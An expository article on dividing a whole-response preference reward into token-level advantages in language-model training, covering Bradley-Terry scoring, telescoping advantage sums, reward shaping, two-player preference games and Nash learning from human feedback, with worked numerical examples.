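# Splitting a Preference Reward for a Whole Response into Token Advantages in Language Models

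## Rewards for whole responses and models that write token by token

A large language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each one based on the text already there. The people who train such a model to be useful mostly judge finished responses, either by rating one response or by choosing the better of two responses to the same question. Training then has to turn one judgment about hundreds or thousands of tokens into changes in how the model picks each token. How to divide such a judgment among many small decisions is an old question in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from rewards, and it takes an unusually clean form in language models.

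### Tokens and prefixes

Language models write text in pieces called tokens. A token can be a whole word, but it is often only part of one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "learning", which a model commonly treats as two tokens, "learn" and "-ing". Every model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

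A language model starts from a prompt, x. It assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, samples one, appends it to the text, and repeats this with the longer text until it samples a special token that marks the end. The prompt and the response tokens written so far are together called the prefix. A model that works this way is autoregressive, and the rule that gives the probability of each next token is its policy, π.

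Let a response y consist of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, and let sₜ stand for the prefix just before token t, that is, x followed by y₁ to yₜ₋₁. The probability of the whole response is then a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | s₁) × π(y₂ | s₂) × … × π(yₙ | sₙ) = ∏ π(yₜ | sₜ)

If a three-token response has next-token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the model produces that response with probability 0.09, their product. This is exact, because the chain rule of probability holds for any distribution over sequences. Cho (2024) notes in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* that the same model can generate a response or score one that somebody else wrote, by reading off the probability of each token in turn.

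Taking logarithms turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so the log-probability of a response splits into one term per token. The reward has no such obvious split, because a judge gives only a single number or a single choice, neither of which shows how much each token contributed.

### From comparisons to scores

Annotators are usually asked to rank two or more responses relative to each other. A mark out of ten would carry more information, but according to Cho, annotators often cannot give an open-ended answer an absolute score. Zeng and colleagues describe a typical pair, in which a student asks how to respond to a professor's email about a delayed assignment. One response recommends a polite apology with a reasonable explanation and supplies a draft. The other advises the student to say that he was busy and leave the professor to deal with it. Most people would easily choose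 the first response but would struggle to decide whether it deserves a seven or an eight.

To train on such choices, developers usually convert them into scores by means of the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out as follows. Each item i has a hidden strength pᵢ greater than zero, and a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), gives

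P(i beats j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Suppose one response scores 3 and another scores 2. The score difference is 1, so the first response's win probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 2 gives about 0.88, and a difference of −1 gives about 0.27.

Scores of 103 and 102 would also give 0.73, so comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine the gaps between scores but not their level. Zeng and colleagues note that, in general, many reward functions fit the comparisons equally well, and one has to set the reward of some reference response to get a unique reward function.

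The Bradley–Terry formula has a psychological interpretation in which a judge perceives each response's score plus some random error and picks the response whose score looks higher at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, the judge's choices obey the formula exactly. The model assumes that a response's score doesn't depend on what it is compared with, so no set of scores fits a judge who reliably prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well, and that seems about right.

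The scores come from a reward model, normally a language model with a small extra layer, which reads the prompt and the complete response and outputs one number. Developers fit it by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the collected comparisons. The loss on a pair is about 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point higher and about 1.31 if it scores the rejected response 1 point higher, so minimising the loss pushes the model to score chosen responses above rejected ones. The resulting score reflects whatever influenced the annotators. Cho gives the example of verbosity, since raters may subconsciously take a longer answer for a better one. Any method that divides the score among tokens also divides that bias among them.

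### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these parts in three steps, as Lambert describes it. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model generate responses to a set of prompts, score each response with the reward model, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established this approach, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

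The last step has a brake built in. The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that chases it without limit will find its mistakes. Developers therefore penalise the policy for departing from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before this step, and maximise

E[R(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here R(x, y) is the reward for the whole response, and E is an average over the policy's own responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the reference model and the less it can change to increase reward.

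Policy-gradient methods, the usual algorithms for this, work token by token. For each token in a sampled response, the algorithm computes the change in the model's parameters that would make that token more likely after its prefix. It multiplies that change by a number and takes a small step. The token becomes more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. Training therefore requires a number for every token, but the judge supplied only one for the whole response.

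### One action or many

How to divide the reward among tokens depends partly on what counts as the model's action. One can treat the whole response as a single action. The model sees a prompt, picks a response, receives a reward, and the episode ends. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, and each possible response is an "arm" to pull. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ possible sequences of just ten tokens. But the model takes only one action, so the reward does not need to be divided.

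Alternatively, one can treat the response as a sequence of small actions. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, define this token-level decision process precisely. The state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the transition from one state to the next consists of appending the token to the prefix. The judge's reward is zero at every step except the last. (Many implementations also charge the penalty for leaving the reference model at each token, so strictly it is only the judged part of the reward that waits until the end.)

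The two descriptions give every response the same probability and the same total reward, and nothing in the model itself is a reason to prefer either. Common practice mixes them. Rafailov and colleagues find it odd that classical RLHF treats each response as a single action when fitting the reward, then optimises the policy over tokens.

Appending a token is a deterministic transition. Adding the token "Canberra" to the prefix "The capital is" can produce only one new prefix. In most reinforcement learning problems, an action influences what happens next but doesn't fully determine it. In Lambert's simplest example, a thermostat can turn on the heater but can't control how fast the room warms. In text generation, the only randomness comes from the policy's sampling of tokens. Zhang (2026) notes in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the field, that this is true of the visible text under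 a fixed model, tokenizer and decoding configuration. It stops being true once the model calls tools or browses the web, because part of the text then comes from outside the model.

When a response is described token by token, its reward has to be divided among the tokens. This is the credit assignment problem, which *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026) defines as how to distribute a training signal to the individual decisions that produced it. The problem predates language models, and *Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) traces it to Marvin Minsky's work of 1961. Each reward now depends on more decisions. Zhang puts a typical response at about 500 tokens for school-level mathematics and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of 2025, averaged about 23,000 tokens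 per problem on one American competition. If the final answer is wrong, the whole response receives a single reward of zero, even though many of its tokens were sensible.

### Return, value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has a standard vocabulary for stating what a decision was worth. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards:

Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

Textbooks usually multiply later rewards by a discount factor so that they count for less. Lambert reports that virtually all RLHF implementations set this factor to 1, which means no discounting, because the reward applies to the whole response and there is no principled reason to give its earlier tokens less weight. Without discounting, a single reward at the end gives every position in the response the same return, R(x, y).

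Averages can. The value of a prefix, V(s), is the return to expect if the policy completes the response from there. The action-value, Q(s, a), is the return to expect if the next token is a and the policy completes the response after that. The advantage is the difference between them:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, yₜ = a]

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

For example, a model asked to name the capital of Australia has written "The capital is". It continues with "Canberra" with probability 0.7 and "Sydney" with probability 0.3. Each name is one token and ends the response, which gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The value of the prefix is 0.7. The action-values of "Canberra" and "Sydney" are 1 and 0, so their advantages are +0.3 and −0.7. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, these advantages average to zero, as advantages do at any prefix. Pan and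 colleagues call a function with this property centred. The earlier tokens "The", "capital" and "is" each have an advantage of zero if each left the chance of a right answer at 0.7.

If a better model is given the same prefix and writes "Canberra" with probability 0.99, the advantage of "Canberra" drops from 0.3 to 0.01, even though the response and its reward are the same. An advantage compares a token with what a particular policy would have done on average, so it is defined only relative to that policy, called the target policy. The arbitrary level of Bradley–Terry scores does not affect the advantage, because adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt raises both V and Q by 100 and leaves A unchanged.

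Appending a token is deterministic, so choosing a token always leads to the same longer prefix. The action-value of a token is therefore the value of the prefix that includes it, if the value of a finished response is defined as its actual reward. A token's advantage is the value of the text after the token minus the value before it, so the advantages along a response add up to its reward minus the value of the prompt. The Canberra example gave the values. For a real model, V is the average reward over every way the policy might finish the text, weighted by probability, and nobody can compute it exactly.

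Researchers have taken three positions on what credit a token should get. The first is that a token's credit is its advantage relative to a stated target policy, which Pan and colleagues interpret as the causal effect of the action on the expected return. The second is Rafailov and colleagues' argument that direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, already yields token advantages as log-ratios, β × log(π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)). The third is to give every token in a response the same signal, or to divide the reward among tokens using weights that need not match their advantages.

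## Token advantages that add up to the reward of one response

Pan and colleagues use a chain of states to show why a token's advantage can be a better measure of its credit than the more obvious choice, its action-value, which is the reward to expect after the token. At each state an agent chooses "up" for a reward of 1 or "down" for a reward of 0, and it moves to the same next state either way. Choosing "up" is therefore always worth exactly 1 more than choosing "down". But the action-value of "up" is 1 plus all the reward the agent can expect afterwards, so it changes whenever the policy changes that later reward. The advantage here depends only on the policy at the current state. If the agent chooses "up" with probability 0.8, the advantage of "up" is 0.2 and the advantage of "down" is −0.8.

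*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) describes the return of a trajectory as the average return plus the variations that the agent's actions caused. For a language model, the reward of every response is exactly the average reward for the prompt plus the sum of the token advantages.

In text, unlike in the chain, each token permanently changes the prefix, so the possible prefixes form a tree. Pan and colleagues warn that in "tree-like" environments, where actions lead to completely different branches, advantages also become unstable as the policy changes. This makes advantages harder to learn during training, but their sum is exact for any fixed target policy.

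### Deriving the sum

Fix a prompt x, a response y of n tokens and a target policy π. As before, sₜ is the prefix just before token t, so s₁ is the prompt alone. Let sₙ₊₁ be the prompt followed by the finished response. The value of a finished response is its actual reward, so V(sₙ₊₁) = r(x, y).

The advantage of yₜ is the value after it minus the value before it:

Aₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Adding up the advantages along the response gives

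A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ = [V(s₂) − V(s₁)] + [V(s₃) − V(s₂)] + … + [V(sₙ₊₁) − V(sₙ)]

Every value between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only V(sₙ₊₁) − V(s₁) is left, which is r(x, y) − V(x), and so

r(x, y) = V(x) + A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ

The derivation also holds for a response written by a person or an older model, and the values and advantages still refer to π. It requires only that r be a number attached to the finished response. If training also applies a penalty at each token, the advantage includes that token's penalty term rₜ, so Aₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). V must then include future penalties, and the advantages add up to the total return minus V(x).

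### A response of two tokens

Suppose a model writes two tokens. The first is *a* with probability 0.6 or *b* with probability 0.4. After *a*, the model writes *c* or *d* with probability 0.5 each. After *b*, it writes *c* with probability 0.25 or *d* with probability 0.75. The judge gives *ac* a reward of 1, *ad* 0.2, *bc* 0.8 and *bd* 0.

The values come from working backwards:

V(a) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

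V(b) = 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2

V(x) = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44

Writing a raises the expected reward from 0.44 to 0.6, so A(a) = +0.16. Writing b lowers it to 0.2, so A(b) = −0.24. If the model writes c after a, the value rises from 0.6 to the actual reward of 1, so the advantage of c is +0.40. The same calculation gives the advantages of the other second tokens.

| Response | Probability | V(x) | Advantage of first token | Advantage of second token | Reward |
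|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ac | 0.30 | 0.44 | +0.16 | +0.40 | 1.0 |
| ad | 0.30 | 0.44 | +0.16 | −0.40 | 0.2 |
| bc | 0.10 | 0.44 | −0.24 | +0.60 | 0.8 |
| bd | 0.30 | 0.44 | −0.24 | −0.20 | 0.0 |

Each row adds up. For ac, 0.44 + 0.16 + 0.40 = 1.

The token c has an advantage of +0.40 after a and +0.60 after b, although bc is a worse response than ac. The expected reward after b was only 0.2, so c raised it by more. In ad, the token a keeps its advantage of +0.16 even though the response scored well below average, because it was d that lowered the expected reward.

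### Centring and the variance of the reward

The proof that advantages are centred at every prefix needs only the definition of V. The value of a prefix s is the average of the values one token later, weighted by the policy's probabilities. Writing sa for the prefix s followed by the token a,

Σₐ π(a | s) A(s, a) = Σₐ π(a | s) V(sa) − V(s) = V(s) − V(s) = 0

In the example, the average at the prompt is 0.6 × 0.16 − 0.4 × 0.24 = 0. After a it is 0.5 × 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 0, and after b it is 0.25 × 0.60 − 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.

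The advantages of the tokens still to come therefore average zero. The running total V(x) + A₁ + … + Aₜ equals V(sₜ₊₁), which is the best forecast of the final reward. This running total is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is always its current value.

Centring also makes the advantages at different positions uncorrelated, provided the target policy writes the responses. Take two positions t and u, with t earlier. By the time the model chooses token u, token t is part of the prefix and Aₜ is a fixed number. Whatever that number is, Aᵤ averages to zero over the possible choices of token u, so the product Aₜ × Aᵤ averages to zero as well. Both advantages have a mean of zero, so their covariance is zero. The variance of a sum of uncorrelated terms is the sum of their variances, and V(x) is a constant for a given prompt. Therefore

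Var(r) = Var(A₁) + Var(A₂) + … + Var(Aₙ)

The rewards in the example have a mean square of 0.3 × 1² + 0.3 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.376. Subtracting the squared mean, 0.44² = 0.1936, leaves a variance of 0.1824. The advantage of the first token has variance 0.6 × 0.16² + 0.4 × 0.24² = 0.0384. The advantage of the second token, calculated over the four responses, has variance 0.3 × 0.40² + 0.3 × 0.40² + 0.1 × 0.60² + 0.3 × 0.20² = 0.1440. These two variances add up to 0.1824, so the choice of first token accounts for about 21% of the variance in reward and the choice of second token for about 79%.

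These advantages are uncorrelated but not independent, because the second is +0.40 or −0.40 after a, and +0.60 or −0.20 after b. If the responses come from another policy, the advantages still add up to each reward, but they need not average to zero, and their variances need not add up to the variance of the reward.

### Why the right total is not enough

The telescoping argument used only V's values at the start and end of a response, which are V(x) and r(x, y). If another function of prefixes, W, has the same values at the start and end of every response, its differences W(sₜ₊₁) − W(sₜ) also add up to r(x, y) − V(x).

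One such function in the example has W(a) = W(b) = 0.44. The first token then always gets zero and the second gets the whole total, so the terms for ac are 0 and +0.56. Another function, with W(a) = 1 and W(b) = −0.4, gives ac the terms +0.56 and 0, and bc the terms −0.84 and +1.20. Both functions reproduce all four rewards exactly. In general, one can choose W freely at every unfinished prefix after the prompt, of which there are two in the example and an enormous number in a real model.

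Centring removes this freedom by requiring the terms to average zero after every prefix. With W(a) = W(b) = 0.44, the second terms after a are +0.56 and −0.24, which average +0.16. With W(a) = 1 and W(b) = −0.4, the first terms are centred at the prompt, since 0.6 × 0.56 − 0.4 × 0.84 = 0, but the second terms after a are 0 and −0.80, which average −0.40. So it isn't enough to check centring at one prefix. This choice of W also gives the wrong variances, 0.4704 for the first term and 0.3840 for the second. Together they are more than four times the variance of the reward, because the second terms largely cancel the first.

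The general proof is short. Suppose that a number c and a function f of the prefix and the next token satisfy two conditions:

- For every response, r(x, y) = c + f(s₁, y₁) + … + f(sₙ, yₙ).
- At every prefix, f averages to zero under the target policy.

Stop after token t, let the target policy complete the response in every possible way, and average both sides of the first condition. The average reward on the left is V(sₜ₊₁). On the right, the first t terms are already fixed and every later term averages to zero. Hence

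V(sₜ₊₁) = c + f(s₁, y₁) + … + f(sₜ, yₜ)

Stopping one token earlier gives

V(sₜ) = c + f(s₁, y₁) + … + f(sₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives f(sₜ, yₜ) = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), which is the advantage. Stopping before the first token gives c = V(x), so the baseline is also determined. Pan and Schölkopf prove uniqueness in a more general setting in the same way, by averaging under the target policy from successively later points.

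To equal the advantage, f must depend only on the prefix and the token. Suppose we instead credit the first token with r(x, y) − V(x) and the second with zero. The credits still add up to the right total, and the credit at each position still averages to zero over everything the policy might write from there. But they are not the advantages, because a token's advantage doesn't depend on later tokens, while the credit for a is +0.56 in ac and −0.24 in ad.

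### Comparing two policies

The telescoping argument is older than its use in language models. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, used it to compare two policies. For language models, their result follows from averaging the identity for a target policy π over responses that another policy μ writes:

V_μ(x) − V_π(x) = E_μ[A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ]

All the advantages here are defined with respect to π, so the improvement from π to μ is the total of these advantages over the tokens that μ chooses. Kakade and Langford's version, the performance difference lemma, also covers environments with random transitions. It discounts later rewards and rescales the values, so it has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Their proof adds and subtracts V_π at every state and regroups the terms. The lecture note *Performance Difference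 Lemma* leaves the undiscounted form for a fixed number of steps as an exercise.

Suppose a new policy μ writes a with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6, writes c after a with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, and keeps the old probabilities after b. Its expected reward is 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2) + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.776, which is 0.336 more than the old 0.44. The old policy's advantages, weighted by μ's probabilities, add up to the same increase. The first token contributes 0.9 × 0.16 − 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.12. After a, the second token's expected advantage is 0.8 × 0.40 − 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.24, and μ writes a with probability 0.9, so this contributes 0.9 × 0.24 = 0.216. After b, the contribution is zero because the advantages are centred under the old probabilities, which μ keeps. The sum is 0.12 + 0.216 = 0.336.

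The practical difficulty is getting the weight of 0.9 right. Weighting the prefixes by how often the old policy reaches them would give 0.6 and a predicted gain of only 0.264. Kakade and Langford call this problem a "measure mismatch" because the advantages that matter are those at states the better policy visits, which the current policy may rarely reach. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, mixes only a fraction α of a new policy into the old one at each update, and they prove a lower bound on the resulting improvement. Centring simplifies the proof because the old policy's share of the mixture has an average advantage of zero at every state.

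The lemma is about averages over many trajectories, which is all Kakade and Langford needed to compare policies. It doesn't by itself divide the reward of one trajectory.

### Potential-based reward shaping

A second line of work concerns how to give an agent feedback before the end of a task without changing what it should learn. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards during the task. If these rewards are poorly chosen, the agent may learn to collect them and neglect the task.

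*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a way to add rewards without changing which policies are optimal. The method assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds to each step's reward the potential after the step minus the potential before it. (With discounting, γ multiplies the potential after the step.) Without further assumptions about the environment, no other additive reward has this guarantee. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) trace a similar result to work by Porteus in 1975.

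This is safe because of the same cancellation. The extra terms along a response add up to the potential of the finished response minus the potential of the prompt, Φ(x). If every finished response has potential zero, the total reward of each response to a given prompt falls by Φ(x), so the differences between their rewards don't change.

If the potential of every unfinished prefix is its value V under the target policy, and the potential of a finished response stays at zero, then the shaped reward of each token is its advantage. The judge's reward is zero until the last token, so the shaped reward is V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) for each earlier token and r(x, y) − V(sₙ) for the last. *Reward Shaping* gives a theorem that shaping lowers the value of every state by its potential under any policy. With V as the potential, every unfinished prefix has a shaped value of V − V = 0, which is another form of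 centring because the remaining shaped rewards have an expected sum of zero.

Any other potential spreads the reward differently. With Φ(a) = 1, for instance, the shaped rewards of c and d after a are 0 and −0.80, and the shaped value of a is 0.6 − 1 = −0.40. Subtracting this value from the two shaped rewards gives +0.40 and −0.40, the original advantages. The advantages stay the same because shaping lowers both the action-value and the value by Φ(s).

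Ng and colleagues' guarantee is no reason to prefer V to another potential, because shaping with any potential preserves the optimal policies. A shaping method can therefore preserve these policies and still give a token a number far from its advantage.

### From averages to single responses

Subtracting a centred function from the rewards leaves the policy's expected return unchanged but can change the variance of the return. Pan and colleagues proved that the advantage is the centred function that minimises this variance, at least for the states and actions the policy can reach.

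For a language model answering a fixed prompt, the variance split makes the result easy to see. If f is centred, then A − f is centred too, so its terms at different positions are uncorrelated. Subtracting f at every token from the reward therefore leaves a variance of

Var(A₁ − f₁) + Var(A₂ − f₂) + … + Var(Aₙ − fₙ)

This is zero only if f equals the advantage at every token the policy might generate. The rest of the reward is then the constant V(x).

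Their theorem also covers a sum that stops before the last token. In the two-token example, the best centred terms for the first token alone are +0.16 and −0.24, and subtracting them reduces the variance from 0.1824 to 0.1440. Including the second token removes the remaining variance without changing the terms for the first. Pan and colleagues call this property disentanglement. They also interpret the sum of the advantages as the total effect of a sequence of actions and link this interpretation to Kakade and Langford's result.

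That work assumed that the target policy had produced the trajectories. Pan and Schölkopf dropped this assumption. They showed that when each action has exactly one possible outcome, as in text generation, the sum of the advantages along a trajectory telescopes to its return minus the value of the starting state, whichever policy produced the trajectory. For environments with chance events, they added a luck term at each step to account for the outcome. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theory to agents that see only part of the state.

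In a plain text response, the luck terms are zero and the prefix contains all the information the model has. If a person answers the example question with bc, which the model would write only one time in ten, the reward is still 0.44 − 0.24 + 0.60 = 0.8. Each advantage is measured against what the model would have done at that point.

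## A preference between two responses as a two-player game

Writing a reward as a sum of token advantages requires a reward for a single response, but annotators usually compare two. A reward model provides one by scoring each response separately. In *Estimating Effects of Tokens in Preference Learning*, Pan, Mordig and Schölkopf (2024) instead treat the comparison as a two-player game. To estimate each token's causal effect on the preference, they extend direct advantage estimation to this game. Pan and colleagues had used that method to learn advantages from an agent's own experience. They apply the extended method to Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of comparisons.

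### Splitting the outcome of a comparison

In a simple version of the game, two players receive the same prompt x. The first writes a response y using policy π, and the second writes y′ using policy π′, without either seeing the other's response. A judge then prefers y to y′ with probability P(y ≻ y′). The first player's payoff is this probability, and the second player's is 1 − P(y ≻ y′). The payoffs add to 1, so the game is constant-sum.

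Let U(s, s′) be the first player's expected payoff when the players have written the prefixes s and s′ and will each finish by following their own policy. Here, the value of the game means U(x, x), the expected payoff before either player writes. Game theorists usually use that term for the payoff when both players play as well as possible. If both players follow the same policy, U(x, x) is 0.5 by symmetry.

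Now imagine an observer who knows both policies, reads all of y and then all of y′, and updates the expected payoff after every token. With n tokens in y and m in y′, the updates are

Aₜ = U(sₜ₊₁, x) − U(sₜ, x) for the first player's tokens

Bᵤ = U(sₙ₊₁, s′ᵤ₊₁) − U(sₙ₊₁, s′ᵤ) for the second player's tokens

where sₙ₊₁ is the prompt followed by the whole of y. After the last token the expected payoff is the actual win probability, so

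P(y ≻ y′) = U(x, x) + A₁ + … + Aₙ + B₁ + … + Bₘ

This is the same telescoping sum as before, applied to one sequence of n + m tokens. As long as the reading order stays fixed, the terms are still centred and, by the same proof, no other centred terms give the right totals.

All signs are from the first player's point of view. When the second player writes a good token, the first player's chance of winning falls, so B is negative. The second player's own advantage is −B.

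The split applies to the win probability, but a single annotator's choice counts as 1 or 0. If the win probability is 0.9 and the annotator picks y, the difference of 0.1 is due to the annotator and is not assigned to any token.

### When credit depends on the other response

Suppose first that the payoff is the score difference, r(y) − r(y′). Because the players write independently, the expected difference is just the difference between two expectations:

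U(s, s′) = V(s) − V′(s′)

Here V and V′ are the prefix values under π and π′. When the first player adds a token, only V(s) changes. The token's advantage is therefore V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), the same as for a single response. It doesn't depend on the other response or on which response the observer reads first. The second player's tokens also keep their single-response advantages, but with the signs reversed.

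This depends on the players writing independently. If the second player could read y before answering, a token in y might change the answer, and the token's advantage would have to include that effect.

When the payoff is a win probability, the credit generally does depend on the other response. The two-token example from the previous section shows this. Its four responses, *ac*, *bc*, *ad* and *bd*, have rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Both players follow the policy from that section, and the judge always chooses the response with the higher reward, tossing a coin if the two are identical. If the first player writes *ac* and the second writes *bd*, the first player wins. The table gives the terms for three ways of accounting for this result.

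| Term | Score difference, either order | Win probability, ac read first | Win probability, bd read first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the game | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a (first player) | +0.16 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| c (first player) | +0.40 | +0.20 | 0 |
| b (second player) | +0.24 | +0.15 | +0.225 |
| d (second player) | +0.20 | 0 | +0.125 |
| Payoff | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The token c gets +0.20 if the observer reads ac first, because c raises the chance of beating an unknown opponent from 0.65 to 0.85. It gets 0 if the observer reads bd first. The observer then already knows that the opponent wrote bd, the worst of the four responses. Both continuations of a beat bd, so c doesn't change the first player's chance of winning.

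This judge is perfectly consistent and has a score for every response. The dependence arises because the win probability is not a linear function of the score difference. The Bradley–Terry formula is also nonlinear, although its curve is smoother. Under this formula, increasing the score difference from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the win probability, but increasing it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03, so improving a response makes little difference when it was already very likely to win.

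There is an exception, and it is a narrow one. Suppose that the credit for choosing y, which is P(y ≻ y′) minus the policy's average win probability against y′, were the same for every y′. The win probability would then be a function of y plus a function of y′. Swapping the responses has to turn P into 1 − P, and this leaves only the form

P(y ≻ y′) = ½ + f(y) − f(y′)

So the credit is independent of the opponent only if the win probability rises in a straight line with a difference in scores.

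The reading order matters more for explaining one comparison than for training on many. The credit for c after a, averaged over everything the second player might have written, is +0.20, the same as when the observer reads ac first. The two values match for every token of the first player because the players write independently, so averaging U(s, y′) over the second player's responses gives U(s, x).

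### Rock, paper, scissors and intransitive preferences

In rock, paper, scissors, no move is better than another against every opposing move, unlike some responses in the last example. Suppose both players choose each move with probability one third, and a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. The value of the game is then 0.5. Rock against scissors scores 1, which is 0.5 above that value, and this difference has to be divided between the two moves.

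An observer who sees the first player's rock still expects a payoff of 0.5, because the opponent is equally likely to lose, draw or win. Rock therefore gets zero. When the observer then sees the opponent's scissors, the expected payoff rises to 1, and scissors gets the whole +0.5. If the observer sees scissors first, scissors gets zero and rock gets +0.5. The payoff comes entirely from the combination of moves, which neither player chose. Averaging the two orders would give each move +0.25, but that isn't the move's advantage in either order.

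Preferences that go round in a circle like this are intransitive. They can arise even if every annotator is consistent. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three people and three responses:

- The first person ranks them y₃, y₁, y₂.
- The second ranks them y₂, y₃, y₁.
- The third ranks them y₁, y₂, y₃.

Two of the three people prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁. If the judge is one of these people drawn at random, each of these preferences has probability 2/3. With uniform play, the response the observer reads first gets zero, as before, and the one read second gets the whole difference between 2/3 and 1/2.

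Scores can't fit such a circle because the score differences around it must add up to zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this a decisive disadvantage of the models that most theoretical work uses to turn scores into preferences. The problem can also arise without a full circle. *COMAL* (2024) points out that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models can't be written as a single one, so two groups of annotators who each fit a Bradley–Terry model may not fit one when combined.

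It is less clear how often real annotators have circular preferences. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, cite psychological evidence of intransitive choices. They also suggest that the accuracy of Bradley–Terry reward models, around 70% in practice, shows how hard it is to describe human preferences in this way. The second argument is weak on its own, because annotators make random errors under the Bradley–Terry model, so even a perfectly specified model would predict many close comparisons wrongly.

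When preferences don't fit the formula, a fitted reward model still returns scores. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's average win probability against the policy that generated the training data, so the scores can change with that policy. If players choose rock, paper and scissors equally often, and a tie counts as half a win, each move has an average win probability of 0.5 and all three get the same score. If the data contain paper half the time and the other two moves a quarter each, scissors has an average win probability of 0.625 and rock has 0.375. The reward model then scores scissors above rock, although rock always beats scissors. Token advantages computed from these scores would add up exactly, but their totals would rank the two moves in the wrong order.

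### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback does away with individual scores. Munos and colleagues train a preference model that reads both responses and outputs the probability that a person would prefer one to the other. They then look for a policy that does as well as possible against its most dangerous opponent:

π* = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)]

If both players follow π*, neither can gain by changing policy, so the pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium. In rock, paper, scissors, π* chooses each move with probability one third. Counting a tie as half a win, this policy wins half the time on average against any opponent, whereas a player who always chooses rock loses every time to one who always chooses paper.

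As in ordinary RLHF, the game penalizes the players for departing from a reference model. Munos and colleagues prove that this penalty makes the equilibrium unique. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better moves more often but not with certainty.

Munos and colleagues argue that such an equilibrium can represent a divided public better than a reward can. In one of their examples, three groups of people have preferences that form a cycle among three responses, and one group is slightly smaller than the others. A policy that maximises a fitted reward always gives one response, but it switches entirely to another if the small group becomes slightly larger than the others. The equilibrium policy gives all three responses with probabilities near one third, and these probabilities change smoothly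 with the group sizes.

Their training method does not divide the win probability among tokens. Leaving out the penalty, it multiplies the change that would make y more likely by

P(y ≻ y′) − ½

and every token of y gets this same number. If both players follow the same policy, the number is the sum of all the A and B terms. A token in y is therefore credited with what the second player did as well as with the other tokens in y. This adds noise but no bias, because the second player's terms average to zero for any given y.

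To try the method, Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise texts. A much larger model, PaLM 2, then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pairing of models. The opponent used in training made a big difference:

| Opponent during training | Win rate against the RLHF model |
|---|---|
| A mixture close to the current policy, with some weight on the initial one | 59.8% |
| The current policy itself | 48.9% |
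| The fixed initial policy | 14.8% |

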